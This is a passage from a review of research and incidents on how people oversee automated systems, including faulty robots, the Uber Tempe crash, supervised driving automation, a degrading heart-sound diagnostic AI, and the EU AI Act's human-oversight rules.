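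Even people who had both aids averaged 52% on the test, compared with 39% for those who had neither. Each question had three possible answers, so guessing would give about 33%. People who reached the goal knew more about the robot than people who failed. That knowledge may have helped them, or people who learn quickly may have done better at both the task and the test.

None of these results measures whether people can detect a robot's errors, because the simulated robot worked as designed and the researchers counted only the users' own mistakes, such as giving an unnecessary command. A 2020 study by some of the same researchers came closer by asking people to spot errors in videos of someone interacting with a robot. Explaining what the robot could do helped them recognise interactions that had gone wrong. But only about a third detected errors that depended on the workings of the state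 machine that controlled it, a program that switches between a fixed set of states according to rules. People who saw the robot as less humanlike were more likely to detect errors.

Communication can also increase trust without helping anyone detect an error. In *Believing in BERT*, Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues (2016) had 21 people make an omelette with three versions of a humanoid robot that handed them polystyrene eggs. Two versions were silent, and only one of them dropped an egg. The third talked and also dropped an egg, then looked sorry, apologised and said it would try another way of handing over the next one.

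When asked which robot they would give the job to, 15 people chose the talking one, although it dropped an egg and took about 50% longer. The other six chose the silent one, which dropped nothing. Everyone could see the egg fall, but the robot's apology reassured people that it had registered the problem. Some also said the talking helped them know what would happen next.

A robot can apologise only for errors that it has detected or that someone has programmed in advance. A robot that apologises for every dropped egg might lead people to expect it to admit all its errors, including using a wrong ingredient that it mistook for the right one. Hamacher and colleagues also suggest that people may lie to a humanlike robot to avoid hurting its feelings, which would make their answers less useful for checking its work.

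### Following a robot after it has failed

People who recognise an error still have to decide whether to rely on the robot next time. In the betting experiment by Violette and colleagues, everyone saw the robot succeed twice after the first video, and 95% then bet on it with a confidence of at least three out of five. This was a reasonable bet against a coin, even for people who had seen the robot fail once in three attempts. But their confidence also returned quickly, without any evidence that someone had fixed the fault.

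People may even carry out an instruction they find odd. One of NAO's errors was to tell people to throw three LEGO blocks on the floor. Of the 19 people on video, 17 threw the blocks and two bent down and placed them there. But Mirnig and colleagues took the participants' laughter and glances as signs of slight discomfort.

Maha Salem and colleagues had found something similar in 2015 with a robot in a specially adapted house. According to Sarkar and colleagues, people who met the faulty version rated it less trustworthy than people who met the working one. Yet more than half of participants followed the robot's unusual requests, such as pouring orange juice over a plant. Obeying did little harm in either experiment, and participants may have felt it was impolite to refuse in someone else's laboratory.

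In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested whether people would still follow a faulty robot when their safety seemed to depend on it. A guide robot led each participant to a meeting room. For half of the participants, it first went into the wrong room and drove round in circles. After the participant closed the meeting room door, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. When the participant came out, the robot was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, although the marked exit they had entered through was still available.

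All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had seen it get lost a few minutes earlier. The researchers then tried more obvious failures with smaller groups. In some cases, the robot broke down on the way to the meeting room and an experimenter told the participant it was broken, but most people still followed it during the emergency. In another version, the robot pointed towards a dark room partly blocked by furniture. Most people did not leave the way they had come in, and some headed for the dark room.

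The first result is hard to interpret. A robot that takes a wrong turn on the way to a meeting may still be able to lead people to an emergency exit, and a back exit that participants had not seen could have been the safer route. Because everyone followed the robot, it is also impossible to tell from this experiment whether its earlier error had made people slightly more hesitant. The dark room is better evidence of misplaced trust because people could see that it was a poor way out.

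Another objection is that participants may have trusted the experimenters rather than the robot. They had volunteered for a university study and could reasonably assume that nobody would put them in real danger. They may also have thought the study required them to follow the robot. If so, the experiment is weaker evidence of how people would behave in a real fire. But the same kind of trust could arise outside a laboratory. Office workers who saw an emergency robot in a corridor would probably assume that the building's managers had tested it.

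Simulated evacuations, in which people make the same choice on a computer, have given different results. In some, people were much less willing to follow a guide robot after seeing it make a mistake. But Mirnig and colleagues report that in a 2014 simulation by Robinette and colleagues, the robot's first error made people think significantly worse of it without affecting their decision to follow it later.

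People in a simulation have time to think and nothing to fear, so they may rely more on what they know about the robot's record. Smoke and a loud alarm could instead make them follow whoever or whatever seems to know the way. The computer studies also differed from the staged fire in the robot's appearance, the building's layout and the mistake people had seen, and any of these differences could have changed their decision. Researchers could separate these explanations by running the same evacuation on a screen and in a building. They could also replace the robot with a human guide who had got lost earlier, to see whether people forgive a robot's mistakes more readily than a person's.

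## Drivers supervising automated cars

A driver who leaves a decision to an automated car may have only two or three seconds to reverse it, whereas someone who follows a lost robot down a corridor usually has time to turn back. How closely the driver must watch depends on the car's level of automation, which SAE International, an engineering body, grades from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, the car monitors the road, and the driver must take over when the car signals. At Level 4, nobody has to take over as long as the car stays within the area and conditions it was designed for.

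Uber intended its test cars to reach Level 4 on fixed routes. While the software was in development, each car carried an operator who had to watch the road as constantly as the driver of a Level 2 car.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars, a modified Volvo XC90, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road had street lighting but no crosswalk at that point. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence:

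| Seconds before impact | What the software registered | What the operator was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, outside the car's path | Looking down, as she had been since about 6 seconds before impact |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | By turns an unknown object and a vehicle, either standing still or driving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | A bicycle, first standing still, then moving along the next lane | Looking down |
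| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path; the car holds back its brakes for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | The collision is still coming; the car sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | The operator's steering switches the system off | Turning the wheel |

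The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software could not predict where she was going. Whenever it relabeled an object, it discarded its record of the object's past positions. It then treated the object as stationary or, if the new label was "vehicle" or "bicycle", soon predicted that it would travel along its lane. Neither prediction fits a person walking across the road. The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

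Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The operator was supposed to take over during the pause if the danger was real, but the car gave her no alert when the pause began. After the pause, the software was allowed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision, not just to make the impact less severe.

An alert at 1.2 seconds might still have come too late for someone who had to look up and find the danger first. But by then the software had been relabelling the object for more than four seconds. The operator's tablet showed only the route and the car's movement, so looking at it would not have revealed the fault. Showing her every uncertain label might have produced many false alarms, the problem that led Uber to add the pause.

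The car's built-in Volvo collision warning and automatic braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere. Uber had removed an automatic safeguard and was relying on a person to do the same job. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its automatic braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates how well the braking would have worked.

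### One operator instead of two

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the car crashed one lap later. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times.

The NTSB called this a typical effect of automation complacency. Moray and Inagaki's defence of people who rarely look is hard to apply here, because at 44 mph the car covered more than 300 feet during her last five-second look away from the road, and a pedestrian can step into the road in far less time.

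She had also completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert because it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. So she could respond quickly to an alert. Such alerts may even have encouraged her to expect one whenever she needed to take over, although the investigators did not establish this.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other used a laptop to record unusual events. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The operator now had to look away from the road occasionally to make notes, and had nobody beside her to notice hazards or to object to her phone use. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

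A second person doesn't guarantee that someone will notice a problem in time, as flight 1951 showed with three pilots in the cockpit. But Uber could also check whether its operators were watching the road by reviewing recordings from a camera that faced them. Supervisors rarely did so. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's videos before the crash.

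The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk among the contributing factors. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again, kept Volvo's braking active and removed the one-second pause. It also installed a new camera system that sent an alert to the car and a report to a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

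### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to detect Herzberg and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. That conclusion assumes that someone who sees a hazard will act on it. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested this assumption in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), on a track in Sweden with 106 Volvo employees who did not work on automated driving.

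In the two most relevant experiments, 76 people each supervised an automated car for 30 minutes while it followed another car at up to 70 km/h. The automated car drove almost perfectly until the lead car swerved around an obstacle, either a filled garbage bag or an inflatable car. The automated car then kept going straight towards the obstacle without braking or giving a warning. The driver could glimpse the obstacle about 11 seconds before reaching it, but the lead car then blocked the view until about three seconds were left.

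All 76 drivers had been told that they were responsible for supervising the car and that it had limitations. The first 16 read a short manual. The other 60 had classroom training that included examples of when to intervene, such as objects in the lane. All the drivers received reminders if they looked away too much, and half of the trained drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

| Preparation | Hands required on wheel | Obstacle | Drivers | Crashed |
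|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | No | Bag | 16 | 5 |
| Classroom | No | Bag | 15 | 4 |
| Classroom | No | Car | 15 | 3 |
| Classroom | Yes | Bag | 15 | 4 |
| Classroom | Yes | Car | 15 | 5 |

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed with their eyes on the obstacle. Nine of the 30 who had to hold the wheel crashed, compared with seven of the 30 trained drivers who did not have to. The groups are too small to rule out a modest benefit from holding the wheel, but it did not prevent all the crashes.

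*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) used videos of the same 76 drivers to examine when each one reacted. About half of the 21 drivers who crashed never started to steer. Interviews suggested that this was because they expected the car to act, as 95% of the 21 said they had. All 21 also said afterwards that they had highly trusted the car to handle the situation, while none of the 26 drivers who reported low trust crashed. High-trust drivers typically began to steer 1.1 seconds before reaching the obstacle and low-trust drivers 1.9 seconds, a difference of about 16 metres at 70 km/h.

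These drivers were looking in the right place and could see the obstacle, but they did not recognise in time that the car was making an error, because a car that is about to steer around a bag looks the same until the last moment as one that is about to hit it. A person driving by hand knows whether they have decided to steer, but a supervisor has to wait to see what the car does or override it without knowing whether that is necessary. The better the car has driven so far, the more reasonable waiting seems.

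The two experiments have weaknesses. Participants rated their trust after the event, so a crash may have changed how much trust they remembered having. Some said that hitting the target probably wouldn't have been dangerous in a controlled test, and the same objection applied to the staged fire with the emergency robot. Nobody in either experiment met the obstacle while driving by hand, so the experiments do not show how many of the crashes were due to automation. Still, it would be surprising if more than a quarter of experienced drivers, steering by hand, hit an obstacle they were looking at.

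### Learning to satisfy the reminder

Half an hour on a track is too short to show how habits develop, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, has followed drivers for longer. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes volunteers who used Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

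Two later studies lasted about a month each. In the first, 29 volunteers drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that one group was distracted for more than 30% of the time it used the system. Some drivers became more distracted as they got used to the system, while others were distracted from the start. If drivers choose to switch automation on when the road is easy, a simple comparison with manual driving will overstate automation's effect on distraction.

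The second study gave a Tesla Model 3 to 14 people who had never used partial automation. Its Autopilot system warned them to pay attention when a sensor in the steering wheel did not detect their hands. According to Electronics360, they drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot. IoT World Today's *Study Finds Drivers Distracted by Automated Technology* reports 3,858 warnings, or roughly one every three miles. Malay Mail (2024) reported that drivers responded in about three seconds, usually by nudging the wheel. Many soon learned how long they had between warnings.

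A driver can satisfy the sensor by nudging the wheel without looking at the road. Reminders based on where drivers look are harder to satisfy without paying attention. In Victor and colleagues' experiments, 11 of the 30 drivers who received no reminders and only brief instructions looked away for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. None of the 16 drivers who received both manual and gaze reminders looked away for that long, but five of them still hit the bag. Monitoring gaze can therefore keep drivers from looking away, as the Tempe operator did, but it can't ensure that they respond to what is ahead.

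Holding the wheel may help with other errors. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which drivers who ignored visual reminders had to put their hands on the wheel, and drivers then dealt better with a car that silently drifted out of its lane. A driver can feel through the wheel that a drifting car is changing direction, but gets no such signal when a car fails to steer around a bag.

### The hardest stretch for the supervisor

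Automated cars are particularly hard to supervise when they need help only occasionally. To see why, suppose a person crashes once every 500,000 miles when driving by hand. The table shows what share of an automated car's dangerous errors that person would have to catch for the supervised car to be as safe as driving by hand, if every missed error caused a crash and there were no other crashes. The figures are invented, and the last column assumes 12,000 miles of driving a year.

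| Miles between dangerous errors | Detection rate needed | How often the driver meets an error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.98% | About twice a week |
| 10,000 | 98% | About once a year |
| 100,000 | 80% | About once in eight years |
| 500,000 | 0% | About once in 42 years |

In the first row, the driver must catch almost every error but gets constant practice and has good reason to distrust the car. In the last row, the unsupervised car is as safe as a human driver. In the rows between, the driver must still catch most of the errors after months or years without seeing one. In the Swedish experiments, 28% of drivers missed a clearly visible error after only 30 minutes in which the car drove well.

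A driver who notices the error still has to regain control, and the time this takes is called takeover time. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* tested 32 people in a Level 2 simulator. When the system reached its limit in a bend, none of them stayed in their lane. They first had to move their hands to the wheel, which lengthened their steering reaction times to between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds. A car at 100 km/h travels 33 to 48 metres in that time. Keeping their hands on the wheel would have saved these drivers time, whereas many of the drivers in Sweden first had to realise that they needed to steer.

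Resuming steering also takes skill. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* explains that a driver's gaze normally guides their hands and that automatic steering breaks this link. It cites an earlier experiment in which people who took over from automatic steering to avoid an obstacle drove less steadily afterward.

A Level 3 car is designed to avoid these problems by requesting help in advance. In the simulator experiment in *Highly automated driving*, drivers could read a text while the car drove, and had eight seconds to take over after a visual and spoken request. *Model-based estimation of the state of vehicle automation* gave drivers 45 seconds when the automated stretch of road was ending, but eight for an unexpected event such as a sensor failure. Requests seem to help. In a later test-track experiment, the car asked drivers to take over before the lead car moved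 aside to reveal roadworks, and nobody crashed.

An automated car can alert its driver to take over only if it detects that it needs help. In the Tempe crash, the software did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. If designers cannot guarantee an earlier warning, the system needs constant supervision, whatever level of automation its maker intends it to reach.

### Recalls and a jury verdict

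US regulators have treated weak driver monitoring as a safety defect. In December 2023, after an investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's controls might not prevent misuse. A software update made alerts more prominent and suspended Autopilot use for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. In 211 of the 467 crashes NHTSA had examined, the car hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether the update had worked, because crashes had continued.

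The problem extends beyond Tesla. In March 2024, IIHS rated the safeguards on 14 partial automation systems from several manufacturers and judged 11 of them poor. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating reports that Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), had run red lights and entered the wrong lane. The agency also asked whether drivers had enough warning or time to intervene. Better monitoring of drivers' attention would not give them more of either.

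Prosecutors and juries have divided responsibility between the supervising driver and the company in different ways. Arizona prosecutors decided not to charge Uber over the Tempe crash, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. In a 2019 crash in Florida, a driver using Autopilot reached for a dropped phone while pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. His Tesla went through a junction and killed a woman standing beside a parked car. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to him and 33% to Tesla, which owed about $243 million, including punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

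### Supervising robotaxis from a distance

Waymo, which runs the largest US robotaxi service, carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. When one of its cars encounters a confusing situation, such as a blocked street, it can send a question to remote staff, who answer or suggest a route. The car stays in control throughout, so the staff do not need a driver's fast reactions. Tesla began its service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat of each car. The employee can watch the road and stop the car but cannot easily reach the steering wheel. In January 2026, Tesla started to offer some rides without an employee in that seat.

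Remote help lets one person serve many cars. In 2023, Cruise's chief executive said that its cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time. If one person covers 20 cars and each needs help 3% of the time, independently of the others, two or more will need it at once about 12% of the time. But real problems are not independent. When a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent a surge of requests for confirmation, and some blocked streets while they waited.

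Remote staff who step in only when a car signals for help cannot catch an error that its software does not detect. In October 2023, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car then pulled over as programmed, dragging her about 20 feet. To prevent the dragging, a remote supervisor would have had to watch that car continuously and stop it within seconds.

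### Crashes prevented and crashes caused

Supporters of automation can accept all of this and still argue that the cars save lives overall. They often cite US regulators' attribution of 94% of crashes to drivers, as Pipkorn and colleagues do, but this does not mean that automation would prevent 94% of crashes. The figure leaves out the crashes that drivers avoided, and an automated car can make errors that a human driver would not, such as losing its record of where a pedestrian was a moment ago.

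Direct comparisons of crash rates are more informative, and they show a larger benefit from systems that do not depend on a supervisor. IIHS has found that automatic emergency braking, which leaves the driving to the person and steps in only when a collision is close, cuts rear-end crashes by about half. Its 2024 research on Nissan and BMW cars found little evidence that partial automation adds any safety benefit. Partial automation may well prevent some crashes by keeping a tired driver in the lane, but the added distraction could cancel this out.

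The strongest results come from Waymo, whose researchers compared 56.7 million miles without a human driver with estimates for human drivers in the same cities in 2025. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The company's own staff did most of the analysis, and serious crashes are rare enough to leave a wide margin of error. The distance is also too short to say much about deaths, since US drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles. Even so, the difference is large enough to be evidence for cars that don't need a person ready to take over. It isn't evidence for the safety of Level 2 cars, which depends on what the driver does when the car makes an error.

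## Physicians working with a heart-sound AI that gets worse

A doctor who accepts a wrong result from a diagnostic AI may not find out for months, if at all, because the harm appears later or in another clinic, whereas a driver whose car makes a dangerous error usually finds out within seconds. The AI can also become less reliable while doctors are using it, for example if the hospital buys new recording equipment or starts to see patients unlike those in the AI's training data.

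Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors notice when a diagnostic AI gets worse. The 48 participants listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal, where "abnormal" mainly meant a heart murmur. For each recording, they saw two pictures of the sound and an AI's recommendation, and they could replay the sound as often as they liked. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, catching 97% of abnormal recordings and correctly clearing 89% of normal ones.

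In fact, the researchers had edited the recommendations so that the AI got worse after every ten recordings. Each block of ten contained five normal and five abnormal sounds:

| Block | AI's reliability | Normal sounds called abnormal | Abnormal sounds called normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 60% | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 50% | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0% | 5 | 5 |

In the last block, the pictures on the screen also came from different recordings than the sounds. This gave participants a second sign that something was badly wrong.

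With the AI's help, participants classified 81% of the recordings correctly in the first block and 58% in the last. All ten of the AI's recommendations in the last block were wrong, so participants were correct only when they rejected them. They therefore caught just under six of the ten errors on average, compared with five if they had guessed. Someone who realised that the AI was always wrong could have caught all ten by doing the opposite of what it recommended.

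Participants also made mistakes when the AI was good. In the first block, the AI was wrong about one recording in ten, so anyone who accepted all its recommendations would have scored 90%. Participants got almost two in ten wrong. At most one of those mistakes can have come from accepting the AI's error, so on average they must have rejected at least 9% of its correct recommendations.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest two alternative tests of successful oversight: the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than the person alone. The participants failed the first test in the first block. In the other three blocks they beat the AI but were less accurate than people working without help, so they failed the second test and would probably have done better with the AI switched off.

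After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned the AI's decline without prompting, and only 18 (37.5%) reported it when asked directly whether the system had changed. Some of those 18 may have realized it only when they heard the question. Many participants had evidently rejected individual errors without concluding that the AI was getting worse. In a hospital, these doctors would protect their own patients from the errors they caught, but they would not report the fault or switch the system off.

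### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The experiment also tested cognitive forcing. The researchers randomly assigned 24 participants to classify each recording and rate their confidence before they saw the AI's recommendation. These participants could then listen again and change their answer. The other 24 saw the recommendation before they heard the recording.

Cognitive forcing is meant to counter people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see (anchoring) and to look for evidence that supports it (confirmation bias). A doctor who has just read the AI's answer of "normal" may listen for a normal heartbeat and explain away a faint murmur. If doctors write down their own judgement before seeing the AI's, they can compare the two.

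Earlier research gave good reasons to try cognitive forcing. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in two cases. In both of those cases, 28% of the 138 radiologists and 42% of the 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine gave a wrong diagnosis. Only 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the others resisted the wrong advice both times. Everyone saw the advice before making a diagnosis, so the experiment shows the problem that cognitive forcing is supposed to solve but does not test whether it works.

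In the same year, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos ran a more direct test, comparing several ways of presenting an AI's nutrition advice to 199 people. In one version, people decided first and then saw the advice. In others, they had to wait for it or ask for it. People relied less on wrong advice in these versions than in versions that simply showed the advice with an explanation. However, they disliked the versions that most reduced this reliance.

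Schlicker and colleagues had therefore preregistered the prediction that participants who judged first would do better. Over the whole experiment, the two groups' accuracy did not differ measurably. In the last block, those who judged first did worse, with 52% correct against 65% in the other group.

This is only weak evidence that judging first is harmful. Based on the reported averages and spreads, the gap of 12.5 percentage points has a standard error of about seven points, so chance could have produced it. But a separate statistical test showed that the groups' accuracy changed differently across the four blocks. Since the groups were about equally accurate overall, the people who judged first were presumably slightly ahead in the earlier blocks, when the AI was still right at least half the time.

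Cognitive forcing may have added little because even the participants who saw the recommendation first had to listen to the recording, and they had as much time as they wanted. In a busy clinic, a doctor who sees "normal" on the screen may not listen carefully, or at all. Making that doctor judge the recording before seeing the recommendation could have a larger effect than it did in a quiet room. Schlicker and colleagues acknowledge that cognitive forcing needs to be tested in such conditions, where doctors have other tasks to do and more information about the patient.

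### Doubting oneself before the machine

The participants who judged first answered before they saw any advice, so the researchers could measure their unaided accuracy. It did not measurably fall over the four blocks, but their confidence in these first answers did.

Confidence in these first answers had dropped measurably by the third block, but trust in the AI did not drop measurably until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that, when the AI disagreed with them, participants questioned their own judgement before they questioned the machine's. A doctor who does this may give up a right answer. In the last block, anyone who changed an answer to match the AI replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

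The difference in timing is less certain than it looks, because a fall in trust was harder to detect. Participants rated their confidence for every recording but their trust only after every fifth, and their trust ratings varied more from person to person. Over the whole experiment, trust fell about as much as confidence in the final answers. On a five-point scale, trust fell from 3.40 to 3.03 and confidence from 3.39 to 3.04.

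Self-doubt would also have been reasonable, given what participants knew. When two sources disagree about whether a sound is normal, exactly one is right. Suppose that a doctor is right about 75% of recordings unaided, and that the doctor and the AI make their mistakes independently. The table shows what happens at different levels of reliability:

| AI's reliability | Disagreements in ten recordings | Chance that the doctor is right in a disagreement |
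|---|---|---|
| 96% (as announced) | 2.7 | 11% |
| 90% | 3.0 | 25% |
| 60% | 4.5 | 67% |
| 50% | 5.0 | 75% |
| 0% | 7.5 | 100% |

A doctor who believes the announced figure should defer to the AI in almost every disagreement. By the second block, this would be a mistake, but the only sign is that the doctor disagrees with the AI on four or five recordings in ten instead of three, which could easily be due to chance or a run of difficult recordings. In the last block, the disagreements are hard to miss, but a doctor who has spent 30 recordings learning to doubt their own hearing may take them as further proof that their hearing is unreliable.

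### How far the result applies

Of the 48 participants, 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were doctors still training under supervision, and only 11 were experienced doctors. Experienced heart specialists might have been more willing to overrule the AI. Experience made no difference to the results when the researchers accounted for it, but 11 experienced doctors are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

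The AI always got worse, so tiredness or boredom could also have lowered accuracy towards the end. However, the unaided accuracy of the people who judged first stayed steady, which is evidence against this. Every participant also heard the same ten recordings in a given block, so an unusually hard set could have affected everyone. The researchers tried to prevent this by testing the recordings in advance and balancing their difficulty.

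In the last block, the AI was always wrong and the pictures did not match the sounds, so the cause of the result is less clear. Some participants may have been confused by the pictures rather than misled by the advice.

Announcing an accuracy of 96% probably made the decline harder to notice, but it was realistic, since companies usually publish test results for their products. In other ways, the task was easier than real work. Half the recordings were abnormal, whereas murmurs are much rarer in most screening programmes, and people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. A real AI would also be unlikely to go from 90% to 0% within 40 patients. It might lose a few percentage points over a year, or do badly only with children or with one brand of stethoscope.

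### Doctors who saw their patients' results

Participants were not told which heart sounds they had classified correctly. They might have noticed the AI's errors if they had seen what happened to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave doctors this kind of feedback in two online experiments, reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*. They analysed data from 105 people in the first and 118 in the second, all of whom said they worked as doctors.

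Each participant saw 60 imaginary patients with a made-up disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The participant decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether that patient recovered.

The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug was useless. At the end, participants rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers took the difference between the two recovery rates as the right answer:

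| Experiment | AI's label | Share of patients treated | Average rating | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| 1 | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| 2 | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2 | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In both experiments, doctors gave the drug more often to patients labeled "high sensitivity" and thought it worked better for those patients. The ratings were almost the same in the two experiments, even though the drug helped in one and did nothing in the other. An earlier version with anonymous internet users had produced the same pattern, so medical training did not prevent it.

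Feedback failed partly because no single result could prove the AI wrong. A patient with high sensitivity may still fail to recover, and one with low sensitivity may get better. To detect the AI's errors, participants had to keep totals in their heads over 60 patients. By contrast, anyone who looked at the gauges in the flight simulator or the egg that the robot dropped could see the error at once.

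The doctors' own decisions also made the labels look right. In the first experiment, the average doctor treated about 27 of the 30 patients labelled as highly sensitive and about 17 of the other 30. At the recovery rates the researchers had set, about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would recover. This difference exists only because the doctor believed the labels and so treated more patients in the first group.

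A doctor could discover that the drug was useless in the second experiment only by comparing treated patients with untreated ones. The average doctor left only six or seven of the "high sensitivity" patients untreated, which is too few for a reliable comparison. In both experiments, the ratings for this group are close to 70, which is the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Participants may have reported this percentage without subtracting the patients who would have recovered anyway.

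A lack of evidence cannot be the whole explanation, though. In the second experiment, the average doctor in the "low sensitivity" group treated 11 patients and left 19 untreated. This doctor could have seen that treated and untreated patients did equally well, yet still rated a useless drug at 47. Vinas and colleagues point to automation bias, confirmation bias and a tendency to assume that a treatment causes recovery when the two often occur together.

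They also acknowledge a more charitable explanation. The doctors knew nothing about the disease or the drug, and nobody had told them whether the AI was experimental or thoroughly tested. Medical training encourages doctors to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Neither experiment had a group of doctors who saw no labels, so we can't tell how well doctors would have judged the drug on their own. The label probably explains the difference between the two groups of patients, but the high ratings for a useless drug may have had little to do with AI.

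### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act relies on human overseers to notice this kind of problem. Under the July 2026 text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do and to monitor it with the aim of "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

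This wording requires that overseers have the means to detect anomalies but sets no minimum detection rate. Even if a hospital gave its doctors a clear display, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, they might still accept four in ten of the AI's errors, as participants did in the last block of the heart-sound experiment.

Awareness of automation bias may not help much either. In the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI and the rest as coming from an experienced radiologist. The radiologists rated the "AI" advice as worse, but the label made no measurable difference to the accuracy of their diagnoses. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, doctors who thought the AI less reliable did not treat patients measurably differently from those who trusted it more. A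 doctor who doubts AI in general still does not know which recommendation to reject. Neither experiment tested a warning about automation bias, though, and a warning with practice cases might help more.

The duty is also hard to enforce, according to *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis published in 2025. Beyond checking whether a manual mentions automation bias, an inspector can hardly tell whether a doctor remembers it late in a night shift. The analysis adds that the Act's focus on providers neglects other causes of the bias, including the work environment. For example, the developer of a heart-sound AI does not decide how many patients a doctor must see in an hour.

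None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as remote biometric identification. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, and the law firm CMS gives medical devices as an example. Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026) explains that a medical AI tool counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an assessment by an outside body. A heart-sound AI that helps to diagnose patients would probably count as high-risk.

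Even then, many hospitals could keep using older systems without meeting the new requirements. A system already in use on the start date falls under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The amendment also allows the Commission to limit duties such as human oversight where a product's own safety law gives equal or better protection.

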